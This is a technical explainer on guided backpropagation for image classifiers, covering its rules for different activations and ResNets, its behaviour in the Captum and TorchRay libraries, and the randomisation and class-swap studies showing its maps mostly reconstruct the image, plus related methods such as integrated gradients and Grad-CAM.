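The deconvnet passes a signal of 3 through unit 2, although that unit was off and a small change to its input would have had no effect. The gradient passes −1 through unit 3, because raising that unit's input would lower the activation being visualised. Guided backpropagation blocks both signals. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to remove negative signals because they belong to units that reduce that activation.

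The finished picture can still contain negative values, because the input image has not passed through a ReLU. After the rule is applied for the last time, the first layer's negative weights can turn a positive signal into a negative pixel value.

Neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, and Springenberg and colleagues call their results "imputed" versions of it. Suppose that a network has one input $x$ and two hidden units, $A = \max(0, x)$ and $B = \max(0, 2x)$, and that its output is $S = A - B$. At $x = 1$, the output is −1, and raising $x$ to 1.1 lowers it to −1.1. The true derivative is therefore

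$$\frac{dS}{dx} = 1 \cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot 2 = -1.$$

Both units are on, but the signal arriving at $B$ is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it. Only the path through $A$ remains, which gives +1. The deconvnet also gives +1. Both results have the wrong sign because the methods leave out the path that lowers the output.

We therefore can't interpret a guided value of 0.02 at a pixel the way we would a derivative, as the effect of a small change to that pixel. The documentation of TorchRay, an attribution library from Facebook, calls such values "pseudo-gradients".

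### Pictures with and without pooling

Springenberg and colleagues first used guided backpropagation on filters from the sixth and ninth layers of their ImageNet network, whose receptive fields are 67 and 131 pixels wide. For each filter, they took the ten image patches that activated it most strongly and projected each activation back to pixels.

They also compared the three rules on the network's highest layers. To obtain switches for the deconvnet, they replaced the strides in the trained network with 2×2 max-pooling, without retraining it. Guided backpropagation produced equally good pictures with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them.

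Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, because the network's weights had been trained without it. As a control, Springenberg and colleagues applied the methods to the last layer of CaffeNet, a replica of AlexNet trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again produced cleaner images than the deconvnet.

According to the paper's abstract, its method applies to "a broader range of network structures" than existing approaches. The experiments support a narrower claim, that guided backpropagation produces clear pictures for networks without max-pooling and the deconvnet does not. Grün and colleagues describe the advance the same way.

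Working without switches is an advantage of guided backpropagation only over the deconvnet. The ordinary gradient doesn't need switches either, and it applies to every network that guided backpropagation does. Guided backpropagation's advantage over the gradient is that it produces sharper pictures.

All the evidence for this was visual. Springenberg and colleagues show the last convolutional layer for four photographs and report no measurement of picture quality or of whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the network.

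Mahendran and Vedaldi provide some independent evidence that switches matter less than the ReLU rule. They compared all eight combinations of two ways to reverse max-pooling and four ways to reverse a ReLU. For max-pooling, they sent the signal either to the recorded position of the maximum or to the centre of the window. For the ReLUs, they applied the gradient's test, the deconvnet's test, both or neither.

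The edges in the image could be recovered only by blocking negative signals on the backward pass. Using the switches made the pictures only slightly clearer than using the centres of the pooling regions. Applying both ReLU tests without switches gave a picture that was arguably crisper than the deconvnet's with switches. These pictures were also judged by eye, but they came from an ordinary network trained with max-pooling.

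### Activation functions other than ReLU

The guided rule depends on special properties of the ReLU. A ReLU's derivative is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so multiplying by it is the same as asking whether the unit was on. For another activation function $f$, ordinary backpropagation multiplies the signal by whatever the derivative happens to be,

$$g' = f'(z)\, g.$$

*Striving for Simplicity* describes the deconvnet's rule for nonlinearities in general as depending only on the backward signal, but it defines guided backpropagation only for ReLUs. Anyone extending the method to other nonlinearities has to make two choices that don't matter for a ReLU: whether to block negative signals before or after multiplying by $f'(z)$, and whether to block signals wherever $z$ is negative.

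Four alternatives to the ReLU are common. The leaky ReLU outputs $z$ for positive inputs and $\alpha z$ for negative ones, where $\alpha$ is a small constant. The sigmoid is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The SiLU, also called swish, is $z\,\sigma(z)$.

Applied to the same inputs (1, −2, 3, −1) and signals (2, 3, −1, −4), with $\alpha = 0.1$, the possible rules give:

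| Activation | Gradient | Block negative signals before multiplying | Block them after multiplying | Block them after multiplying, and wherever $z < 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 0, −1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Leaky ReLU | (2, 0.3, −1, −0.4) | (2, 0.3, 0, 0) | (2, 0.3, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Sigmoid | (0.39, 0.31, −0.05, −0.79) | (0.39, 0.31, 0, 0) | (0.39, 0.31, 0, 0) | (0.39, 0, 0, 0) |
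| GELU | (2.17, −0.26, −1.01, 0.33) | (2.17, −0.26, 0, 0) | (2.17, 0, 0, 0.33) | (2.17, 0, 0, 0) |
| SiLU | (1.86, −0.27, −1.09, −0.29) | (1.86, −0.27, 0, 0) | (1.86, 0, 0, 0) | (1.86, 0, 0, 0) |

The leaky ReLU causes the least trouble. A unit with a negative input still passes a fraction $\alpha$ of its signal, which a researcher can keep or discard. Both choices should give similar pictures if $\alpha$ is small, since three such units in a row shrink a signal to a thousandth when $\alpha = 0.1$. Springenberg and colleagues used leaky ReLUs in their largest CIFAR-10 network because these units sped up training, but their published pictures come from networks with ordinary ReLUs.

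The test on the forward input has no clear meaning for a sigmoid unit, which outputs 0.5 at $z = 0$ and is most sensitive to its input there. In the example, the unit with input −2 has a derivative of 0.105 and the one with input 3 has a derivative of 0.045, so blocking negative inputs would remove the more sensitive of the two. One could still block negative backward signals, but a sigmoid network has no pattern of on and off units to take the place of switches.

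GELU and SiLU resemble the ReLU for large positive or negative inputs, but both dip below zero in between. Their derivatives are therefore negative for inputs below about −0.75 in a GELU and −1.28 in a SiLU, and a negative derivative reverses the sign of the signal.

Because a GELU's derivative can be negative, it matters whether guided backpropagation blocks negative signals before or after multiplying by that derivative. If it blocks them before, a signal of 3 arriving at a unit with input −2 leaves as −0.26, so the layer still passes on a negative signal. If it blocks them after, a signal of −4 arriving at a unit with input −1 leaves as +0.33 and counts as support. Each such effect is small, because the derivative never falls below about −0.13 for a GELU or −0.10 for a SiLU. But a deep network has many of these units, and nobody can tell from the formula alone how much the effects add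 up.

"Guided backpropagation" can therefore refer to more than one method on a GELU or SiLU network. TorchRay's documentation similarly states that the deconvnet is defined for standard networks with ReLUs and may need modification for others.

### Skip connections

ResNets usually do have ReLUs, but they also add each block's input to its output, which none of the networks that Springenberg and colleagues visualised did. In the original design, a block computes

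$$y = \max\big(0,\; x + F(x)\big),$$

where $F$ is a short stack of convolutions with ReLUs between them.

The sum needs no special rule. Raising either of its terms by a small amount raises the sum by the same amount, so the backward pass sends a copy of the signal along each path. If $\tilde g$ is the signal after the guided rule at the block's final ReLU, the signal that reaches $x$ is

$$\tilde g + B_F(\tilde g),$$

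where $B_F$ is the guided backward pass through the stack $F$.

Suppose that $\tilde g = 2$ at some position and that the stack returns −3 there. The total is −1, so the ReLU at the end of the previous block stops it. If we instead blocked negative signals on each path before adding them, the 2 from the skip path would continue. The published rule acts only at ReLUs, so blocking after the addition follows it more closely. But the result depends on this order, a question that did not arise in the original paper.

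The other parts of a ResNet cause no difficulty. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, so the backward pass only multiplies by the first. Where the number of channels changes, the skip path contains a 1×1 convolution, which the backward pass treats like any other convolution. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that rules for linear layers (with an added constant), max-pooling and ReLUs are enough to reverse VGG, GoogLeNet, Inception and ResNet, up to the layer before the softmax.

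A later version of the ResNet moves the ReLUs inside the stack, so a block computes $y = x + F(x)$ with no ReLU after the sum. A signal can then travel back through many blocks along the skip paths without passing through a ReLU, so neither of the guided tests applies to it. Guided backpropagation still runs on such a network, but it blocks less of the signal, and its result should be closer to the ordinary gradient.

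### Pictures from residual networks

Researchers began using guided backpropagation on residual networks soon after those networks appeared. In 2016, Grün and colleagues applied it to AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, using one photograph of a wombat and one of a space shuttle. They thought the more accurate networks produced more sharply focused visualisations.

This is only an impression from two photographs and four networks. The networks also differ in depth, kernel size and pooling, any of which could affect how sharp a picture looks. The example does show that the method runs on a ResNet and produces recognisable pictures.

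Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) examined individual channels of a trained ResNet-50 in *Visualizing Residual Networks*. At the output of each residual block, they found the nine ImageNet validation photographs that activated a channel most strongly, then used guided backpropagation to project each activation back to pixels. They mention no special treatment of the skip path.

They followed the same channel through successive blocks of a stage. This makes sense in a ResNet, because the skip path adds channel 150 of one block to channel 150 of the next. One randomly chosen early channel responded to slightly curved dark lines after the first block of its stage, and to loops and tighter curves after the next two. In a late channel, which they picked as an interesting example, tandem bicycles appeared in one of the top nine photographs after the first block, six after the second and all nine after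 the third. Other channels changed little.

Chu and colleagues concluded that residual blocks refine existing features. They looked for similar pairs of units in conv4 and conv5 of AlexNet, which has no skip connections, and found few pairs that shared more than one of their top photographs.

Most of this evidence comes from the photographs rather than from guided backpropagation. Its projections did help to interpret a late channel that responded to men in suits. Many of the photographs could have been of weddings, but the projections highlighted the suits' collars, which suggested that the channel detects clothing.

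The study was a course project that showed about ten channels, some chosen because they were striking. It did not compare guided backpropagation with other methods or test whether the highlighted pixels affected the activation.

### What the software actually changes

Most people who use guided backpropagation rely on a library, which may run without an error on a network that the method doesn't fit. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, finds the parts of a network that belong to the class `torch.nn.ReLU` and attaches a hook to each one. A hook is a small function that runs during the backward pass. This one sets the negative values of the ordinary gradient at that ReLU to zero, which gives the guided rule.

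If a network contains no ReLU modules, Captum attaches no hooks and leaves the backward pass unchanged, so it returns the plain gradient as the guided backpropagation result. This should happen with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses GELUs in place of ReLUs, and with networks that have only leaky ReLUs, sigmoids or SiLUs.

Captum doesn't warn the user when this happens. It displays a message that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations, but it does so before looking for any, so the message appears whether or not it finds any.

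Whether guided backpropagation works on a ReLU network can also depend on how the code applies the ReLUs. A PyTorch program can apply a ReLU as a separate module or by calling a function. Both give the same output, but Captum can attach hooks only to the module. Captum's *FAQ* warns that guided backpropagation and deconvolution will not work properly with the functional form. The *FAQ* also excludes models compiled with PyTorch's JIT system, which don't support hooks.

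In Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.common*, TorchRay temporarily replaces PyTorch's ReLU functions with versions that use the guided backward rule. PyTorch's ReLU modules call these functions internally, so the replacement should affect both the modules and direct function calls. TorchRay leaves other activation functions unchanged, and according to its documentation, standard backpropagation may be inappropriate for new types of layer.

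| How the network applies its activations | Result from Captum | Result from TorchRay |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU as a part of the network | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation |
| ReLU as a function call | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid, GELU or SiLU | Plain gradient | Plain gradient |

In a network that mixes ReLUs with other activations, the library blocks negative signals only at the ReLUs, so the result differs from both the gradient and guided backpropagation as Springenberg and colleagues defined it.

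Captum's guided backpropagation could easily mislead a comparison between architectures. If it produces much sharper pictures for a ResNet-50 than for a ConvNeXt, the reason may only be that Captum blocked negative signals in the ResNet but not in the ConvNeXt. Computing the plain gradient as well would reveal the problem, because for the ConvNeXt it would be identical to the guided backpropagation result.

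## Whether guided backpropagation shows what the network used

Springenberg and colleagues judged guided backpropagation by how its pictures looked, but a picture can look right for reasons that have little to do with the network. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline a bird in a photograph without using a network. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so an outline of that object looks like a good explanation of the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps from an Inception v3 network with an edge detector's output, and the maps from guided backpropagation were among the most similar.

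A saliency map is faithful if the pixels it highlights are the ones that affected the output. A map's sharpness is no evidence that it is faithful. A faithful map should at least change when researchers change the network enough to alter its decisions, and they can test whether it does.

### Replacing the weights or the labels

In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the top down, until the whole network was random. After each step they compared the new map with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained.

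They randomised Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, training each on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They used four measures of similarity, the last two only for ImageNet:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with signs | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive |
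| Rank correlation without signs | The order of the pixels by the size of their values |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Local patterns of brightness and contrast |
| Correlation of gradient histograms | The directions of edges in each part of the map |

As a check, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures gave averages within 0.002 of zero.

The plain gradient's map changed when they randomised the weights. The guided map showed no change in any network, however many layers were random.

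Part of that second result came from a bug in the code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug kept guided maps identical even when early layers were random. It may also have affected an example in which guided maps of an X-ray looked almost the same for a trained Inception v4 and a completely random one. But in Sixt and colleagues' own test on VGG-16, the guided map stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. Guided maps therefore seem to depend on part of the network, but not on its late layers.

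In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about which images belong to which class, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. The gradient maps again changed substantially. The guided maps also changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of a digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations.

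Adebayo and colleagues also showed how a network can produce edges without having learned them. Suppose that a network applies one 3×3 filter $w$ to a grey image and adds up the ReLU outputs to get a score $S$. If $z(p)$ is the input to the ReLU at position $p$, the derivative at pixel $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x(u)} = \sum_q w(q)\,\mathbf{1}[z(u-q) > 0].$$

The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform region they are all on or all off, so the map is flat. Near an edge the pattern changes, and the edge shows up in the map even if $w$ is random. The guided rule gives the same result here because every signal passed back to a ReLU is 1.

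### How random filters redraw a photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel went further and argued that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, whatever the class. They began with a network that has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. All its weights are random, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. If $y_j$ is the $j$-th patch of the image and $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, the score for class $k$ is

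$$S_k = \sum_j \sum_i V_{ijk}\,\max(0,\; w_i \cdot y_j),$$

where $V_{ijk}$ is the weight from filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the class. Guided backpropagation then puts the following sum at patch $j$:

$$\sum_i \max(0, V_{ijk})\;\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]\; w_i .$$

The first factor is the "backward ReLU", which blocks negative signals, and the second is the usual test of whether the unit was on.

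Suppose a patch has only two pixels, $y = (1, 0)$, and there are eight filters. The filters come in four pairs, with weights (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). In each pair, one filter has a class weight of +1 and the other −1. The filters whose first weight is 1 are on, and the rest are off.

| Method | What it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The four filters that are on, with their class weights' signs | (0, 0) |
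| Deconvnet | The four filters with positive class weights, on or off | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | The two filters that are on and have positive class weights | (2, 0) |

Only the guided result points in the same direction as the patch. If a second class had the same weights with their signs reversed, so that everything supporting the first class counted against the second, the guided result would still be (2, 0).

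The same thing happens on average with many random filters. The active filters all have a positive dot product with the patch, and their components perpendicular to it cancel, so their sum points along $y_j$. The class weights only multiply the result by a positive factor that is about the same for every class. Guided backpropagation therefore returns a copy of each patch, scaled to a standard length, and the overlapping copies add up to roughly the original image. The proof treats all patches as equally strong and ignores the image's border.

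The gradient gives noise because positive and negative class weights cancel. The deconvnet also gives noise in this network, because it includes filters that were off. With max-pooling, the deconvnet starts to recover the image too. The position that a pooling window selects usually has a positive activation, so using the switches has much the same effect as checking whether each filter was on, which the deconvnet doesn't do.

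Local connections matter because they keep the filters small. The number of filters needed for an error $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $p/\epsilon^2$, where $p$ is the number of weights in a filter. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, $p$ is 27, and about a thousand filters or a few more are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network each unit covers the whole image, so $p$ is very large. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave a clearer picture for a random convolutional network with 64 filters than for a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units, even though they had shrunk the fully connected network's image to 64×64 pixels.

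### Swapping the class in a trained network

Trained weights aren't random, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters recover only part of the image. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, so a patch without an edge activates few of them and is missing from the recovered image. Later convolutional layers remove more patches.

To explain why the class still makes little difference, they compared two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that their weights had very similar distributions. This is the weakest step in the argument, because two units can have the same distribution of weights even if their large weights are on completely different inputs.

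The experiments are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet test images, Nie and colleagues computed a trained VGG-16's maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

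They also mixed trained and random layers. The guided picture lost more of the background as they loaded trained weights into more of the convolutional layers, but training the fully connected layers made hardly any difference. The picture became blurry when they randomised only the first convolutional layer, but stayed clean when they randomised only one of the last convolutional layers. This agrees with the corrected version of the randomisation test, in which a guided map depends on learned weights, but mainly on those in the earlier layers.

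### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods also ignore late layers, and explained why for one group. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a class score and divides it among the units one layer down, then divides their shares among the units below, until it reaches the pixels. One popular version passes back only positive contributions. If $h_i$ is the activation of lower unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight to upper unit $j$, unit $i$ receives the fraction

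$$Z_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\, w_{ij} h_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\, w_{kj} h_k)}$$

of unit $j$'s share. The whole map is then a product of matrices, $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n v$, where $v$ selects the class and no matrix has a negative entry.

Such products tend to lose the information in $v$. Suppose that every layer has two units and the same matrix,

$$Z = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

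Starting from "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), the shares are:

| Layers passed | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 4 | (0.506, 0.494) | (0.494, 0.506) |

After four layers, the two maps are nearly identical. Each layer averages the columns of the product so far, using only non-negative weights, so the columns can only move closer together. In the limit they all point in one direction $c$, and the product is a rank-one matrix $c\gamma^T$ for some vector $\gamma$. Multiplying it by any $v$ gives $(\gamma^T v)\,c$, so the class can change only the strength of the map, and normalisation removes that difference before the map is displayed.

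The theorem excludes sequences of matrices whose limit has a column of zeros or two perpendicular columns. The identity matrix, for example, has perpendicular columns and never mixes the two units, so "cat" and "dog" stay separate. Convolutions with 1×1 kernels don't mix positions, so convergence happens only within each position.

A theorem about infinitely many layers may not apply to a network with sixteen, so Sixt and colleagues also simulated random non-negative matrices with sizes based on VGG-16's layers. The columns became identical, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications.

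Negative entries make it possible to escape. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1), which are still perpendicular, and they remain so after any number of layers. But negative entries don't guarantee it. A common version of LRP that also passes back negative contributions, with half the weight of positive ones, still converged in practice.

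Guided backpropagation is not covered by the theorem, because its matrices can contain negative weights and its backward ReLU makes the pass nonlinear. For that method, Sixt and colleagues refer to the argument by Nie and colleagues. Their measurements nevertheless put it in the same group. On 200 ImageNet images, they found that explaining a random class gave almost the same map as explaining the correct one:

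| Method | Does the map depend on the late layers? |
|---|---|
| Gradient, and gradient multiplied by the input | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvnet | Hardly |
| LRP with only positive contributions | Hardly |

The pattern was the same for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so skip connections don't solve the problem. DeepLIFT avoids it because positive and negative contributions can affect each other as they are passed back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Methods that average ordinary gradients, such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, also avoid this particular failure, as do methods that only alter the input.

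In one visual example from *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of a VGG-16 had been randomised. A modified version of LRP removed much of that structure.

A method that avoids convergence isn't necessarily faithful. Sixt and colleagues cite a study in which Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how far its accuracy fell. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than choosing pixels at random.

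### Objections to the randomisation tests

The result of a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients looked insensitive to randomisation when they ignored the signs of the pixel values, because the outline of the bird remained visible. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Sixt and colleagues had the opposite problem with LRP, because randomisation sometimes only flipped the sign of the map. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher score. This objection is weaker for guided backpropagation, because class swaps and visual comparisons agree with the similarity scores.

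Randomising the layers from the top down leaves the early layers trained until the end, so most of the forward pass is unchanged in the first steps. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, describe an argument by Binder and colleagues that this kind of randomisation also roughly preserves the scale of the activations, so the units that were strongly active still contribute most. If the map stays similar after randomisation, this may partly reflect features that the trained and randomised networks share.

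Zheng and colleagues doubt that large activations are the reason. They computed maps for a trained VGG-16 from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% that were above zero. The two maps differed for early layers, but for higher layers both were almost the same as the original map.

A third objection is that the task itself may make the maps similar. In MNIST the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a good map for a trained network should highlight it, and a map for a random network may well do so too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the similarity then reflects the images more than the method. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture.

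In one experiment, Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on images that each paired an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from a second group, such as a baboon. The label depended only on the first object. After fine-tuning, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon. With random weights, or before fine-tuning, both methods highlighted both objects. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the gradient over guided backpropagation.

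Their examples show that guided maps can reflect what a network has learned. But they present selected maps without measuring similarity, and their test doesn't isolate the effect of the final layers. Fine-tuning may have taught the convolutional layers to respond less to baboons, in which case a guided map would leave out the baboon even if it didn't depend on the final layers at all. The result is therefore compatible with the experiments by Nie and colleagues. A stricter test would be to give one trained network a picture of two objects it can recognise, and check whether the map shifts when the chosen class changes.

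### A threshold in place of the sign test

RectGrad, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2019, generalises the guided rule. If $a$ is a ReLU's output and $g$ the signal arriving from above, RectGrad passes on

$$g' = g \cdot \mathbf{1}[a\,g > \tau].$$

With $\tau = 0$, RectGrad is guided backpropagation, because $a$ is never negative and the product is positive only when both $a$ and the signal are. A higher threshold also removes weak contributions. Suppose three units have activations of 1, 3 and 0.2 and signals of 2, 0.5 and 4. The products are 2, 1.5 and 0.8, so guided backpropagation passes all three signals, while RectGrad with $\tau = 1$ blocks the third, although it is the largest. In practice, researchers choose $\tau$ to block a fixed share of the signals. Zheng and colleagues used 90% and Sixt and colleagues 98%.

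The threshold makes the picture cleaner but does not restore the lost information. Sixt and colleagues found that RectGrad's maps also do not depend on the late layers. RectGrad finally multiplies the result by the image and removes negative values, which brings still more of the photograph into the map.

Zheng and colleagues offer one explanation for RectGrad, guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP. All three remove terms that would make the backward signal less similar to the forward activations. They measured how closely a map $R$ resembles the image $x$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

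$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{R \cdot x}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}.$$

In VGG-16, they began with the ordinary gradient and switched layers to the guided rule one at a time, from the top down. The map became more similar to the image as they switched more layers. It was more similar with random weights than with trained ones, as Nie and colleagues would have predicted.

The 2025 study also relaxes two of Nie and colleagues' assumptions. First, the weights need not follow a normal distribution, as long as they favour no direction. Weights drawn evenly from a ring worked about as well as normal ones, but weights drawn independently between −1 and 1, which favour the corners of a square, worked much worse. Second, the backward signal need not be independent of the activations. The simple proof requires this independence, which Zheng and colleagues note is lost in a deep network. They prove that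 if the signal reaching a layer is already aligned with that layer's activations, the signal passed to the layer below is better aligned, provided that the layer's weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The weight vectors in the trained VGG-16 did not meet this condition, so the theorem is only a rough guide to trained networks.

Zheng and colleagues dispute part of Sixt and colleagues' account. When they set most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence that the maps are sensitive to some changes in the late layers. The objection is fair for guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which the rank-one theorem does not cover. It is weaker for LRP, because a matrix that is mostly zeros can easily have all-zero or perpendicular columns, and the theorem excludes those cases.

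If a guided map is a filtered copy of the image, one can feed it back into the network as an input. Zheng and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and compared the last layer's evidence for the predicted class when the network was given the image and when it was given the map. The images fell into two groups: those for which the evidence was largely preserved and those for which it changed a great deal. The network's original predictions were more often correct in the first group. This is a correlation in a single network, but using the map as an input fits the theory better than reading its pixel values as importance scores.

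### Pictures of units and explanations of classes

Most of these tests concern class scores, which depend on every layer. A picture of a unit in the middle of a network depends only on the layers below it, and guided backpropagation does respond to early layers. For an active first-layer unit, it returns the unit's filter. For a second-layer unit, it adds up the active first-layer filters with positive weights to that unit, so the picture still reflects the unit's own weights. With each further layer, the sum includes more filters, and the picture should depend more on the photograph and less on the unit.

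A guided picture is thus useful for finding which part of a photograph contributed to a strong activation, such as the suit collars picked out by the projections of one ResNet-50 channel. It is poor evidence that this unit, and not its neighbours, responds to collars. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Mahendran and Vedaldi had already shown that some backpropagation methods distinguish poorly between neurons. A simple check is to make a guided picture from the same photograph for another unit at the same position. If the two pictures look alike, only the choice of photographs reflects what is specific to the first unit. A more direct test is to cover the highlighted region and measure the activation again, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square.

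A guided map can't show why a network chose "tabby" over another class, because the map for the other class would look much the same. It also omits the evidence against "tabby", which the backward ReLU blocks. The outlines in the map may suggest the wrong kind of evidence. Sixt and colleagues point out that such methods highlight contours, although Geirhos and colleagues had found that ImageNet networks respond more to texture.

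Claims about a decision need an experiment on the image. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide an image into regions and look for a small set $A$ that supports the prediction. If $f$ is the network's response for the class, such as its probability, they score the set by

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(\text{only } A \text{ visible}), \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - f(\text{everything except } A \text{ visible}).$$

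A set that scores 0.9 on both is enough to produce the prediction, and hiding it nearly eliminates the prediction. Masked images differ from the photographs a network was trained on, so its response to them may be unreliable. But these scores concern the chosen class, and one can compute them for the brightest regions of a guided map as easily as for any others.

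## Gradient methods on transformers and other recent architectures

Most vision transformers use GELUs, for which guided backpropagation has no single definition. Other gradient-based methods do not depend on the activation function, and researchers routinely use them on transformers. But "applies to a network" can mean that software returns a map, that the method has a rule for every operation in the network, or that the maps do well in tests. Captum returns a guided backpropagation map even for a ConvNeXt, which uses GELUs. Integrated gradients needs no special rules for a vision transformer, but when *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested it on one, it located objects hardly better than chance.

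### What each method needs from a network

The plain gradient needs only a differentiable network, and so do three methods that combine gradients from several versions of an image. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often all zeros, to the photograph $x$, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S_c\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt,$$

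where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. This helps when a score has stopped responding to the feature that raised it. Suppose that $S = x - \max(0, x - 1)$, which rises with $x$ up to 1 and then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a saliency map shows nothing. On the path from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. That is exactly how much the score rose, and in general the values add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$.

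SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image, while VarGrad computes their variance. The two can rank pixels in opposite orders. If a pixel's derivative is 2 in every noisy copy, SmoothGrad gives 2 and VarGrad gives 0. If the derivative alternates between 3 and −3, SmoothGrad gives 0 and VarGrad gives 9. VarGrad therefore marks pixels whose influence changes with the noise, which need not be the pixels with the most influence.

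Class activation maps (CAMs) need a network that ends in a particular way. The last convolutional layer must feed into global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions, and then into a single linear classifier. If $a_k(p)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, and there are $P$ positions, then

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_p a_k(p) = b_c + \frac{1}{P}\sum_p M_c(p), \qquad M_c(p) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k(p).$$

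The score is the average of the map $M_c$ plus the constant $b_c$, so $M_c$ shows how much each position adds to the score. This calculation works for ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, which end in global average pooling and one linear layer, but not for AlexNet and VGG-16, because they have several fully connected layers instead.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, removes that restriction by computing the channel weights from gradients:

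$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k(p)}, \qquad L_c(p) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k\, a_k(p)\Big).$$

In a network with global average pooling and a linear classifier, every derivative in the sum equals $w_{c,k}/P$, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map up to a constant factor, with negative values set to zero. In other networks it is an approximation, because a single average weight per channel cannot reflect how the network's use of that channel varies by position. The method still needs a layer whose activations form a spatial map. That map is usually small, often 7×7, and is then enlarged to the size of the photograph.

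Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation picture, pixel by pixel, so it needs both a spatial map and ReLUs. The product looks sharp, and it changes with the class mostly because the Grad-CAM map does. Each cell of a 7×7 map covers 32×32 pixels of a 224-pixel image, so nearly all the detail within a cell comes from guided backpropagation, which hardly depends on the class.

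Attention-based methods need attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers,

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1},$$

where $A_l$ is averaged over heads and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection. The map is the row of the final matrix that belongs to the class token. Rollout uses neither gradients nor class scores, so it gives the same map for every class.

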